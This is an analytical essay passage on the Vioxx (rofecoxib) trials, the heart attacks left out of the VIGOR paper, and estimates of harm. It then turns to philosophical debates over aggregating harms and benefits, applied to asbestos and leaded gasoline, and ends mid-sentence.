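Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib, a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins and related chemicals. The enzyme has two main forms. COX-1 works all the time. It helps maintain the stomach lining and helps platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, stick together. COX-2 appears mostly in inflamed tissue, where it makes the prostaglandins that cause pain and swelling.

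Ordinary NSAIDs block both COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, while blocking COX-1 exposes the stomach to ulcers and makes them bleed more easily. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites estimates that these complications cause more than 100,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year in the United States. *Gastrointestinal Toxicity of NSAIDS* (1999) calls the death figure conservative and compares it with the number of Americans then dying of AIDS.

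In theory, a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain without harming the stomach. In early trials, doctors who examined patients' stomachs through an endoscope found fewer ulcers in those taking the new drugs. Many such ulcers never cause trouble, so it was still unclear whether patients would have fewer dangerous bleeds.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck paid for a trial, VIGOR, to settle the question. Between January and July 1999, doctors at 301 centers in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half, chosen at random, took 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The others took a standard dose of naproxen, 500 milligrams twice a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug, and the median patient stayed in the trial for nine months.

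Naproxen and rofecoxib (Vioxx) relieved arthritis equally well. Stomach events (bleeds, perforations, blockages and ulcers with symptoms) occurred at a rate of 4.5 per 100 patient-years on naproxen and 2.1 on rofecoxib, where a patient-year is one person followed for one year. The rates of complicated events (perforations, blockages and severe bleeds) were 1.4 and 0.6.

Heart attacks were more common on rofecoxib. Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) published the full count of 20 patients with heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, or 0.74 and 0.15 per 100 patient-years. Multiplying all these rates by ten gives the number of cases per 1,000 patients treated for a year.

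| Events per 1,000 patients treated for a year | Naproxen | Rofecoxib | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach events | 45 | 21 | 24 fewer |
| Complicated stomach events | 14 | 6 | 8 fewer |
| Heart attacks | 1.5 | 7.4 | 6 more |

Severe bleeds made up most of the complicated events, and rofecoxib prevented about seven of them per 1,000 patients. If a complicated stomach event is as bad as a heart attack, rofecoxib has a small net benefit of about two events per 1,000. Counting milder ulcers increases that benefit. But the heart attack figure is based on only 24 cases, and the true rate on rofecoxib could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 20 times the rate on naproxen. If naproxen's rate was 1.5 per 1,000, rofecoxib added between 1 and 28 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer bleeds but not fewer deaths during the trial. The death rate was 0.5 percent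 on rofecoxib and 0.4 percent on naproxen, a difference too small to mean much.

### How the answer depends on the patient

On average, rofecoxib avoided 8 bleeds and added 6 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, but the added heart attack risk varied widely between patients. About 4 percent of the people in VIGOR should have been taking daily low-dose aspirin because of a history such as an earlier heart attack or angina, but the trial did not allow it. In this group, 8 patients on rofecoxib and none on naproxen had heart attacks, or about 76 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. Among everyone else, rofecoxib added about 3.

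A patient's risk of stomach complications matters as much as their heart risk. Suppose that rofecoxib cuts complicated stomach events by 60 percent, as it did in VIGOR overall, and triples heart attacks, as it did among patients with no reason to take aspirin. The next table applies those ratios to two invented patients, with figures per 1,000 similar people treated for a year.

| Patient | Stomach events on naproxen | Heart attacks on naproxen | Stomach events avoided by switching | Heart attacks added by switching |
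|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past ulcer, healthy heart | 30 | 1.5 | 18 | 3 |
| Healthy stomach, heart disease | 5 | 10 | 3 | 20 |

Under these assumptions, switching causes fewer heart attacks than it prevents complicated stomach events only if a patient's risk of such a stomach event is more than 3.3 times her risk of a heart attack. A patient who fears a heart attack more than a bleed would set the threshold higher.

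Maarten Boers, a rheumatologist who had advised two other drug companies, argued in 2007 that for most patients the danger to the heart "is dwarfed by the risk of an ulcer, bleed or perforation." VIGOR's results support this if we count every ulcer, but not if we count only complicated events. He also pointed out that patients at high risk of heart disease should be taking aspirin anyway. Aspirin blocks COX-1, so these patients would probably lose much of Vioxx's stomach benefit.

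### Merck's explanation for the heart attacks

A trial that compares two drugs cannot show whether one causes heart attacks or the other prevents them. Merck thought naproxen prevented them. Naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, as aspirin does, and rofecoxib does not, so naproxen might protect the heart while rofecoxib had no effect on it. This was a reasonable hypothesis. Before VIGOR began, its designers already thought ordinary NSAIDs might reduce heart and circulatory events, so they arranged for independent committees to review them.

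The published paper presented its numbers in line with this view. It gave the risk of stomach events on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, as 0.5, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib, as 0.2. Berman objects in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the reversal hid a nearly fivefold increase in heart attack risk on rofecoxib. A reader skimming the paper would have seen two small numbers that both looked reassuring.

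To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Shari Targum, who reviewed the data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the idea. Eleven studies of patients in ordinary care, when combined, later suggested that naproxen might lower the risk by about 14 percent, and the Merck-funded ones found a larger effect than the rest. A 14 percent reduction would make rofecoxib look about 1.2 times as risky as naproxen, but the difference to be explained was about fivefold.

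There was also a mechanism by which Vioxx might cause heart attacks. COX-2 seems to help blood vessels make prostacyclin, which stops platelets from clumping. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore weaken this protection against clotting while COX-1 continued to promote clotting. A study that Merck sponsored before approval found lower levels of prostacyclin's breakdown products in the urine of people taking Vioxx.

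Merck and its critics argued about that study in the letters that followed Krumholz, Ross and colleagues' *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, wrote that the company had included the study in its FDA filings and that newer evidence cast doubt on the mechanism. Krumholz and colleagues, who had consulted for people suing Merck, replied that the filing left out the outside researchers' conclusion that COX-2 plays a major role in making prostacyclin. They also quoted a pre-approval FDA review that found clotting events seemed more frequent on rofecoxib than on placebo in six-week studies, though those studies were too small to be conclusive.

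By the end of 2000, Merck's randomized trials in arthritis and similar conditions had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times the risk on the comparison treatments. Splitting the trials by comparison treatment gives Merck's explanation some support. The risk ratio was 2.9 against naproxen, about 1.6 against other NSAIDs and 1.0 against placebo. But the placebo trials were short and recorded so few heart attacks that they could not rule out a tripling of the risk, and chance could easily have produced the differences between these ratios.

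The cause made little difference to a patient choosing between the two drugs. Targum wrote that, for the heart, "naproxen would be the preferred drug." The cause mattered more to patients who might otherwise have taken ibuprofen or nothing at all, and to anyone deciding whether Vioxx should stay on sale.

### The three missing heart attacks

The paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 included 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. It gave only percentages, so readers could not see the number. In November 2005 the journal's editors received a Merck memorandum, obtained by subpoena in a lawsuit, showing that at least two authors knew about the other three heart attacks by 5 July 2000, two weeks before the first of two revisions was submitted. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart and circulatory problems from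 the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

Adding the three heart attacks raises the ratio between the drugs from 4.25 to 5. All three happened to patients with no reason to take aspirin, raising the count in that group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The paper had reported that the difference in this group was not significant, which suggested that the danger was confined to a few patients who should have been on aspirin. Curfman and colleagues called that conclusion misleading. The difference still falls short of the usual standard of significance when the three are included, but with so few heart attacks, a non-significant result was weak evidence of safety even before the correction.

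Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance and "did not materially change any of the conclusions," according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*. ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* reports the company's statement that it told the FDA about the heart attacks in 2000 and presented them publicly to the agency's advisers in February 2001. Mayer added that the journal's editor had known about them since August 2001 and raised the alarm only after trial lawyers sought testimony from the journal. The editors said they had known since 2001 but believed the heart attacks came too late for the paper.

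Cut-off dates are normal in clinical trials, but this one stopped the count of heart attacks earlier than the count of stomach events. The published stomach rates imply about 2,700 patient-years in each group (56 events at 2.1 per 100 patient-years), which is the whole trial. The heart attacks in the paper came from only about 2,300 patient-years in each group. A doctor who used the paper to compare bleeds with heart attacks therefore had a complete count of the bleeds but not of the heart attacks.

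### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The APPROVe trial gave the clearest evidence about the naproxen hypothesis, because it compared Vioxx with a placebo rather than with naproxen. Merck was testing whether three years of Vioxx would keep polyps from growing back in the bowel. The trial enrolled nearly 2,600 people, half of whom took the ordinary dose of 25 milligrams a day. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives 1.5 clotting events, mainly heart attacks and strokes, per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Vioxx therefore added about 7 events per 1,000 patients a year.

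Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. The company stressed that the difference between the groups in APPROVe had become clear only after 18 months, so short-term users had little to fear. But few events occurred in the early months, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller difference then. Health Imaging's *Lancet*, a news report on a later follow-up of the patients, quotes the investigators' conclusion that their data were "compatible with an early increase in risk," which seemed to last about a year after treatment ended. In VIGOR, which used twice the dose, the gap had begun to widen within a few months.

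### How many heart attacks Vioxx caused

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, estimated with colleagues in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, meaning heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. The calculation follows a simple formula:

Extra cases = patient-years of use × normal rate of heart disease × (relative risk − 1)

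Pharmacists had filled 106.7 million American prescriptions for Vioxx, 17.6 percent of them for high doses. Graham took a relative risk of 5 for high doses from VIGOR and 2 for standard doses from APPROVe. He used a normal rate of 7.9 to 12.4 cases per 1,000 patient-years, the range in the comparison groups of earlier studies.

At the lower rate, standard doses add 7.9 cases per 1,000 patient-years and high doses add 31.6, for a weighted average of about 12. A total of 88,000 cases therefore implies 7.3 million patient-years of use, or about 25 days per prescription. With the same use, the higher rate gives about 138,000 cases, close to Graham's upper figure.

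High doses account for almost half of this total, and their relative risk of 5 is the least certain number in the formula. It is based on 24 heart attacks in VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than with no drug. Graham's team had also found lower relative risks among 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan. Compared with people who had stopped taking NSAIDs at least two months before, the risk was about 1.2 times as high on standard doses and 3 times as high on high doses. Using those ratios in the same formula gives roughly 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases. Berman cites press coverage of an FDA report from November 2004 that put the number at 27,785.

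These totals do not subtract the stomach events that Vioxx prevented. If its users avoided 8 complicated events per 1,000 patient-years, as in VIGOR, there would have been about 58,000 fewer such events over 7.3 million patient-years. But VIGOR's patients were unusually prone to bleeding, since more than half took corticosteroids. *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials* lists an earlier pooled analysis of rofecoxib trials in which the drug prevented about 13 stomach events of all kinds per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 24 in VIGOR. Reducing the 58,000 in the same proportion gives about 30,000. Vioxx probably did more harm than good nationally, because most combinations of these estimates give many more heart cases caused than stomach events prevented, and Graham cites a national estimate that 44 percent of such heart cases are fatal. However, the lowest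 heart estimate combined with the highest stomach estimate would favor the drug.

### A smaller stomach benefit

Lawsuits later gave outside researchers access to Merck's trial data, including VIGOR's. Among the VIGOR patients who were not taking corticosteroids, 9 on rofecoxib and 10 on naproxen had complicated stomach events. In this group, rofecoxib avoided about one event per 1,000 patients a year, compared with 8 in the whole trial. Almost the entire benefit was among corticosteroid users, who by subtraction had 7 events on rofecoxib and 27 on naproxen.

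The published paper contained a hint of this. It reported a relative risk of 0.7 for all stomach events in patients not taking corticosteroids and 0.4 in those who were, but concluded that the difference could be due to chance. Chance may well have played some part, because the litigation figures imply that among people on rofecoxib, those taking corticosteroids had fewer complications than those who were not. That is unlikely to be a real effect, since corticosteroid users are normally at greater risk.

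Even so, the finding matters a good deal for the defense of Vioxx, because the drug was originally approved for long-term use in osteoarthritis, and most people with that disease do not take corticosteroids every day. If the trial's corticosteroid result is right, many of the osteoarthritis patients who took Vioxx accepted a higher risk of heart attack for almost no protection against the most serious stomach events.

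### The other drugs a patient could take

Patients who needed protection from bleeding could also take an ordinary NSAID with a drug that shields the stomach, such as an acid-reducing proton-pump inhibitor. Another option was celecoxib, a COX-2 drug sold as Celebrex. *What do we know about communicating risk?* collects studies that compared users of various painkillers with people taking none. In its table, celecoxib users had 1.0 to 1.3 times the risk of a serious stomach bleed that non-users had, and rofecoxib users had 1.9 to 2.1 times the risk. For heart and circulatory events, one review in the table found 0.96 times the risk with celecoxib and 1.26 times with rofecoxib.

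If those figures are right, Vioxx was worse than its main competitor on both counts, whatever its advantage over naproxen. But the figures come from patients whose doctors chose their drugs, so people with weaker stomachs may have been more likely to get one drug than the other. Celecoxib also had risks. In December 2004 researchers halted a trial of celecoxib for preventing polyps after patients on 400 milligrams a day had 2.5 times as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo, and those on 800 milligrams had 3.4 times as many.

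*Cyclo-oxygenase-2 selective inhibitors and nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* compares COX-2 drugs as a group with ordinary NSAIDs. Per 1,000 patients a year, the COX-2 drugs prevented 8 complicated stomach events and added 0.8 heart attacks, strokes or vascular deaths, though that increase could be due to chance. Some ordinary NSAIDs may also harm the heart. A commentary quoted by Health Imaging warned that patients who switched to them from a COX-2 drug might have the same heart risk and two to three times the risk of a serious stomach complication.

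In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the benefits of Vioxx justified letting it back on the market, but Merck never returned it to sale.

### Benefit and risk in the same person

Vioxx protected the stomach of the same patient whose heart it put at risk, so judging whether the exchange was worthwhile did not require weighing one person's loss against another's gain or getting consent from third parties. As with the old rabies vaccine, a patient who knew the odds could accept them for herself. By contrast, other people's children breathed the lead from a driver's gasoline, and the insulators who died of asbestos disease were seldom the people whom the insulation saved from fires.

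Patients could also weigh the risks by their own values, whereas a decision based on a national total has to be the same for everyone. A patient who had nearly died of a bleed might reasonably accept a few more chances in a thousand of a heart attack, while one whose father had died of heart disease at fifty might refuse the same odds.

This kind of consent requires information that patients were not getting. In August 2000 the figure skater Dorothy Hamill told the television interviewer Larry King that Vioxx had given her "a new life." According to Berman, Merck had scripted her remarks, viewers were not told this, and she did not mention heart attacks. Her relief was probably genuine, but VIGOR had found that naproxen relieved arthritis just as well, so pain relief was not a reason to choose Vioxx over naproxen. The American label did not describe VIGOR's heart findings until April 2002.

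Patients also could not learn about the risk from experience. Heart attacks are common in people old enough to have arthritis, so when a patient on Vioxx had one, neither she nor her doctor could usually tell whether the drug was responsible. Only trials with thousands of patients, like those Merck had run, could show the added risk.

To make an informed choice in 2001, a patient needed to know roughly that, among 1,000 people taking Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, 8 fewer would have a serious stomach complication and 6 more would have a heart attack. She also needed to know that the heart attack figure was very uncertain and that her own odds depended on her history. Knowing this, a woman with two past bleeds and a healthy heart might still have chosen Vioxx. After September 2004 she no longer could, though she could still ask for celecoxib, or for naproxen with a drug to protect her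 stomach.

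## Whether gains to many can outweigh harms to a few

Asbestos and leaded gasoline, unlike Vioxx, put some people at risk mostly for the benefit of others. Anyone who says that such a product does more good than harm is combining some people's gains and other people's losses into one total. Philosophers call this aggregation, and many deny that the total can justify harming someone.

### The separateness of persons

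People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being in total, applies the same reasoning to a whole society. On this view, a loss to one person is worth accepting if other people gain more.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to weighing gains and losses across different people as if they all fell to one person. Utilitarianism, he wrote, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an essay defending utilitarianism, quotes the passage as the most famous statement of the complaint. A dental patient who endures an hour of pain gets the benefit of healthy teeth herself, but a neighbor who falls ill from a solvent leak gets nothing from the money that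 the factories saved.

Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that using one person for another's benefit does not sufficiently respect "the fact that he is a separate person." Both men built theories on this objection, but Rawls wanted social institutions to work to the advantage of the worst-off, while Nozick defended strong individual rights and a minimal state.

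The philosopher R. M. Hare thought the objection confused. The Philosophy Etc blog post *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes his reply that utilitarianism simply gives equal weight to everyone's interests, as equal concern for people requires. Hare was right that someone can add up interests without forgetting whose they are. But his reply does not explain why the neighbor should be content with a total in which other people's gains outweigh her illness.

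### Taurek's coin and Scanlon's transmitter room

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected aggregation more completely than almost anyone else. He imagined owning a supply of a drug that six dying people need. One of them, David, needs all of it to survive, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

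Taurek imagined telling David that the deaths of the five would be worse than his own. David might answer, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five stands to lose his life, as David does, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Taurek thought the same about pain, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and that a stranger who owned it could give it to David for the same reason. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, questioned this inference, using a choice between saving one stranger's arm and another stranger's life. Even if the first stranger may save his own arm, it does not follow that a bystander may save it for him and let the other die, because the bystander would not have to sacrifice his own arm to save the other's life.

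Few people can accept what Taurek's view implies for public safety. An inspector with time to stop only one of two leaks would have to toss a coin, even if one leak would kill one person and the other would kill fifty. The view also would not help a manufacturer, because it rules out adding up benefits and harms across people, which the net-benefit defense depends on.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rejected only some ways of adding up gains and harms across people. Munoz Darde quotes his best-known example, in which equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is showing a World Cup match to a huge audience, and if the rescuers wait until it ends, Jones will spend an hour in severe pain. Scanlon said that they must free him at once, however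 many people are watching.

This verdict follows from Scanlon's theory, contractualism, which judges conduct by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Only individuals can object, so Scanlon compared their complaints in pairs. Jones's complaint is an hour of agony, and each viewer's is fifteen missed minutes of football. Jones's complaint is stronger than any single viewer's, and the viewers' complaints can't be combined into a larger one because the audience is not an individual.

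A company whose product saves each customer a few dollars and kills a few workers is in much the same position as the television station. It can point to large total savings, but no single customer can claim that her savings matter more to her than a worker's life mattered to him.

### The case for adding

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends a conclusion most people find absurd, that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one early death. He argues through a series of steps, each comparing one harm with many cases of a slightly lesser one. A broken ankle is worse than a sprained ankle, but enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. Likewise, some large number of mutilations is worse than one death. Norcross then fills in the steps between mutilations and ankle injuries. If one death is less bad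 than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, then one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

An opponent can reject this chain by denying one of its steps. The first is the most promising one to deny, since death seems different in kind from injury, but she then has to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other conscious being in the universe. She can instead deny transitivity, the principle that "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next. Norcross replies with a runaway trolley whose driver must choose among one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the headaches are worse than the legs, the legs worse than the death and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better.

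The argument most relevant to products concerns speed limits. Norcross notes that a national limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and that the main drawback would be inconvenience. Most people do not think the country is obliged to adopt it. Those who find 50 a reasonable limit face the same question about 40, 30 and the abolition of private cars. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes a similar argument about electricity. Some coal miners will die horribly, but few people think this obliges anyone to give up the electricity produced from the coal.

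Norcross then looks for a moral difference between accepting road deaths for convenience and killing one person to cure headaches. He considers eight and rejects them all:

- Nobody can name the people whom a higher speed limit kills. But a governor who bombed a city without knowing who was still alive there would be as guilty as one who first took down the survivors' names.
- Voters choose the speed limit. But many victims are children, and most adults who do vote are not voting on speed limits.
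- Drivers benefit from faster roads. But some victims are pedestrians, or people who die from the extra air pollution.
- Travelers accept the risk. But many people cannot reach a grocery store or a doctor any other way.

He also rejects arguments based on the difference between killing people and letting them die, or between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. Either difference might make a death somewhat worse, he says, but neither could make one death worse than any number of others.

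But Norcross considers these differences one at a time, except for the last two, which he also considers together. Ordinary driving combines many of them. People share its benefits and risks, which Hansson calls reciprocity, and nobody knows beforehand who will die. Perhaps people tolerate road deaths because roads improve each person's own prospects, not because they think enough convenience outweighs a life.

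### Adding only comparable claims

Many people would save a large number of patients from paraplegia rather than save one life, but would not let anyone die to spare any number of others a headache. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with first outlining a theory that fits both judgments. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed it under the name Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count and helps the side with the larger total. Other philosophers call such views limited aggregation.

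Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a weaker claim counts against a stronger one. The test is whether the person with the weaker claim, if he owned the treatment, may use it on himself rather than give it to the stranger with the strongest claim. He may keep it to avoid paraplegia, even though the stranger will die, but not to avoid a headache. Claims to avoid paraplegia therefore count against a claim to avoid death, but claims to avoid headaches do not.

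An online survey asked 532 people whether enough cases of paraplegia, or enough headaches, could outweigh a death. Most (63.9 percent) thought that enough cases of paraplegia could but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2 percent would save the life in either case, and only 4.1 percent gave the utilitarian answer that both could outweigh it. Voorhoeve warns that the sample, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, was not representative even of philosophers.

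Under limited aggregation, a maker could not count small savings to customers against a death, but could count lives saved against lives lost. This would keep much of what people find reasonable in the net-benefit defense while excluding the part that resembles the football match. It also blocks Norcross's chain, because a lost finger may count against a lost hand, and a lost hand against a life, without a finger counting against a life.

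The same feature invites an objection, because it can make the choice between two groups depend on who else needs treatment. Suppose a hospital must choose between saving many people's fingers and saving a few people's hands, and there are enough fingers at stake to outweigh the hands. Then a patient arrives who will die without the same treatment. The fingers no longer count, because they are too minor to set against a life, but the hands still do. If there are enough hands to outweigh one death, the hospital should now save the hands, although it should have saved the fingers before the patient arrived and neither group has changed. Voorhoeve recognizes this objection and defends the theory against it.

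The philosopher Joe Horton has raised a related problem, which he calls a fatal dilemma. According to Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions of the theory let a losing group overtake the winning group even when more and stronger claims are added to the winning side. Other versions avoid this, but they allow two losing groups to win by merging, even when the two groups that beat them also merge. Hart argues that the dilemma is neither fatal nor really a dilemma. Even so, officials would find it awkward to apply a rule whose answer can depend on which cases they group together.

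A more immediate difficulty in applying Voorhoeve's view to hazardous products is that he considers only decisions with certain outcomes, about people already ill from natural causes. A manufacturer imposes a risk and seldom knows who will be hurt. Comparing people's claims first requires deciding whether to discount the claim of someone exposed to a one-in-a-million risk of death because the risk is so small, or to give it the full weight of a claim to avoid death.

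### A small risk to 100 million people

Suppose a fuel additive makes driving cheaper, and its fumes reach everyone in a country of 100 million people. Each year, each person saves $15, directly or through lower prices, and runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying from the fumes. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies in a given year is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

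Suppose also that each person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. A regulator who totals the benefits and harms finds $1.5 billion of benefit and $1 billion of harm (100 million people × $10), so the additive passes with a net benefit of $500 million.

Contractualists do not add up gains and losses across people, so they ask what objection each person could make to the additive. Judged ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, the additive gives everyone a $15 benefit and a risk that she values at $10, so nobody has a complaint and everyone would lose from a ban. Judged ex post, by what finally happens to each person, about 100 people have died. A ban would have deprived each survivor of at most $15, which is trivial compared with a life, so each of the dead could have rejected the additive as Jones could reject the football broadcast.

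*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defense of the ex ante view. On this view, the right policy satisfies the strongest individual claim, where a person's claim depends on the policy's expected value to her. The view gives the same answer about the additive as the regulator's total, but it can give a different answer when the risk falls on fewer people. Suppose that the fumes are harmless to the public and that the same 100 deaths occur among the 10,000 workers who make the additive. Each worker has a 1 in 100 chance of dying. At $10 for each one-in-a-million risk of death, that costs her $100,000, against a saving of $15. Higher wages might change this, which is a question of consent and compensation. In the last row of the table, the fumes kill 100 members of the public whom a blood test can identify in advance.

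| Who runs the risk | Expected deaths | Adding everything up | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, 1 in a million each | 100 | Allow | Allow | Reject |
| 10,000 workers, 1 in 100 each | 100 | Allow | Reject | Reject |
| 100 people identified in advance | 100 | Allow | Reject | Reject |

The regulator's total is the same in every row. The ex ante view is sensitive to how the risk is distributed, which seems right, but it also depends on what people know. The first and last rows could describe the same country before and after someone invents the blood test. A maker could keep its additive acceptable under this view by choosing not to develop the test, though the same 100 people would die. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, lists this among the view's faults, saying it gives moral weight to irrelevant information about identity.

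A comparison in Norcross (1998), *Great harms from small benefits grow*, raises another problem for the ex ante view. He thinks most people would agree that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, since about five of them would die. But if the one victim is known, she has by far the strongest claim, so the ex ante view would expose the five million. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that such results should lead contractualists to judge risks ex post.

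The ex post view also has a problem: it forbids far too much. Roads and bridges lead to some deaths, and each victim could object that other people's convenience was not worth her life. The economist John Broome called the result "moral gridlock." Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that neither view gives contractualists what they want. Under the ex post view, almost every useful activity has a victim who could veto it. The ex ante view permits roughly what aggregation permits, because people who know only their odds will usually choose whatever is best on average.

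Most contractualists try to avoid this choice by judging certain harms ex post and uncertain ones ex ante. Scanlon would free Jones at once, but he would let the station build new transmission towers for better reception, even though some of the builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, provided that the station takes adequate precautions and the builders consent. Kamm allows a town to buy an ambulance that speeds, if its speed saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. She does not allow the town to agree in advance that the driver must not brake for a pedestrian in the road, even when the five patients would die if the driver braked. By then the pedestrian knows that the agreement is against her interest.

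Fried thinks the distinction between risky and certain harm is too weak to support this argument. No harm is certain beforehand, since even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire. The same act can also look risky or certain depending on how one describes it. If a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million and ten million people receive it, the manufacturer will naturally emphasize that each person's risk is tiny, while the families of the dead will emphasize that about ten deaths were nearly inevitable.

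Suikkanen proposes judging a policy by both the harms people finally suffer (ex post) and the risks they have to live with (ex ante). This is sensible, but it does not say how much each should count, and the verdict on the additive depends on that. The ex ante answer seems better for a risk spread thinly over everyone who benefits, because the ex post answer would also forbid driving. But the ex ante answer is acceptable only if the maker has honestly tried to find out whether some people face a much higher risk than others.

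### Asbestos workers and children who breathed lead

Fried accepts one exception to simply adding up gains and harms, a veto for people who face a much greater expected harm than everyone else. She calls the veto desirable but expects it to matter rarely, because society usually does not know who runs the greater risk. It often matters for hazardous products, however, because factory managers know who works in the factory.

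Insulators who handled asbestos are the clearest example, because 34 percent of deaths in their union were from diseases that asbestos can cause. At the 1913 rate, an American had about a 0.6 percent chance of dying in a fire over a 70-year life, so preventing every fire death would have lowered the average person's risk by only that much. Some of the union's lung cancers would have occurred anyway, but even if asbestos caused only half of the deaths from these diseases, an insulator's added risk would still be more than 25 times the average person's gain.

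Maines's argument for asbestos survives part of this objection. She weighed deaths from disease against deaths from fire. These harms are comparable, so limited aggregation allows us to consider how many people face each. A parent whose child might have died in a burning school had a claim as serious as an insulator's. This reasoning does not justify using asbestos in gutters and toothpaste, since no number of slightly cheaper gutters could outweigh a case of mesothelioma. The fire argument also does not excuse the way the work was done. Scanlon would permit building the towers only with adequate precautions, which the men who sprayed asbestos in New York did not have.

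The objection applies equally to the men who died making tetraethyl lead, because cheaper fuel for millions of drivers does not justify their deaths.

The children who breathed the exhaust are a harder case, because the loss was small for most of them. McFarland and colleagues' total of 824 million IQ points is a sum across people, and Taurek could say that no one suffered that total. A critic who refuses to add up different people's losses has to compare one child with one driver. For the children born in the late 1960s, who lost 5.9 points on average, this comparison is enough to condemn leaded gasoline. Without lead, a driver who burned 600 gallons a year and paid 2 cents more for each would have been $12 a year worse off, which is a much weaker complaint than the child's.

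The pairwise argument weakens as the dose falls. A child who lost half an IQ point would never notice, and no test could detect the loss in her. If 100 million children each lost half a point, the country would lose 50 million points, yet no child would have a strong complaint. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar tension in preventive medicine, where helping the people most at risk and helping the greatest number can require different policies. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits many people's intuitions about such cases but perhaps not all of them. Applied to lead, the view favors the most heavily exposed children and gives much less support for protecting the rest.

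Harms too small for anyone to notice still matter, because small doses add up within one body. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to an electrical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, and he can never feel the difference between one setting and the next, yet at the top he is in agony and would return all the money to go back. Norcross answers that some of the steps must have made him worse off, whether or not he could tell. In the same way, the lead from one more car on the street can harm a child even if no parent could see the effect.

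To condemn lead exposure that harms each child only slightly, a critic has to add up the harm across all the children, so she must also let Ethyl add up the small savings to drivers. When EPA added up both in 1985, the benefits of cutting lead came to more than three times the extra cost of refining.

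## Who gains, who is exposed, and whether they agreed

A national total such as EPA's 1985 estimate does not show which people saved money and which breathed the lead. A company can more easily justify a risk to people who share in the benefit or have accepted the risk.

### Gains and risks from leaded gasoline

In March 1923, a month after leaded gasoline went on sale, Midgley wrote to Kettering that they could capture 20 percent of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, according to Kovarik. If the 3 cents was the whole premium that drivers paid, the profit would have been nearer 2 cents a gallon, or about $24 million, because TEL cost up to a cent to make and distribute. Kovarik says that profits reached ten times Midgley's figure within a decade, which seems high because $360 million at 3 cents a gallon would have taken 12 billion gallons, as much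 gasoline as Kettering expected the whole country to burn in 1925.

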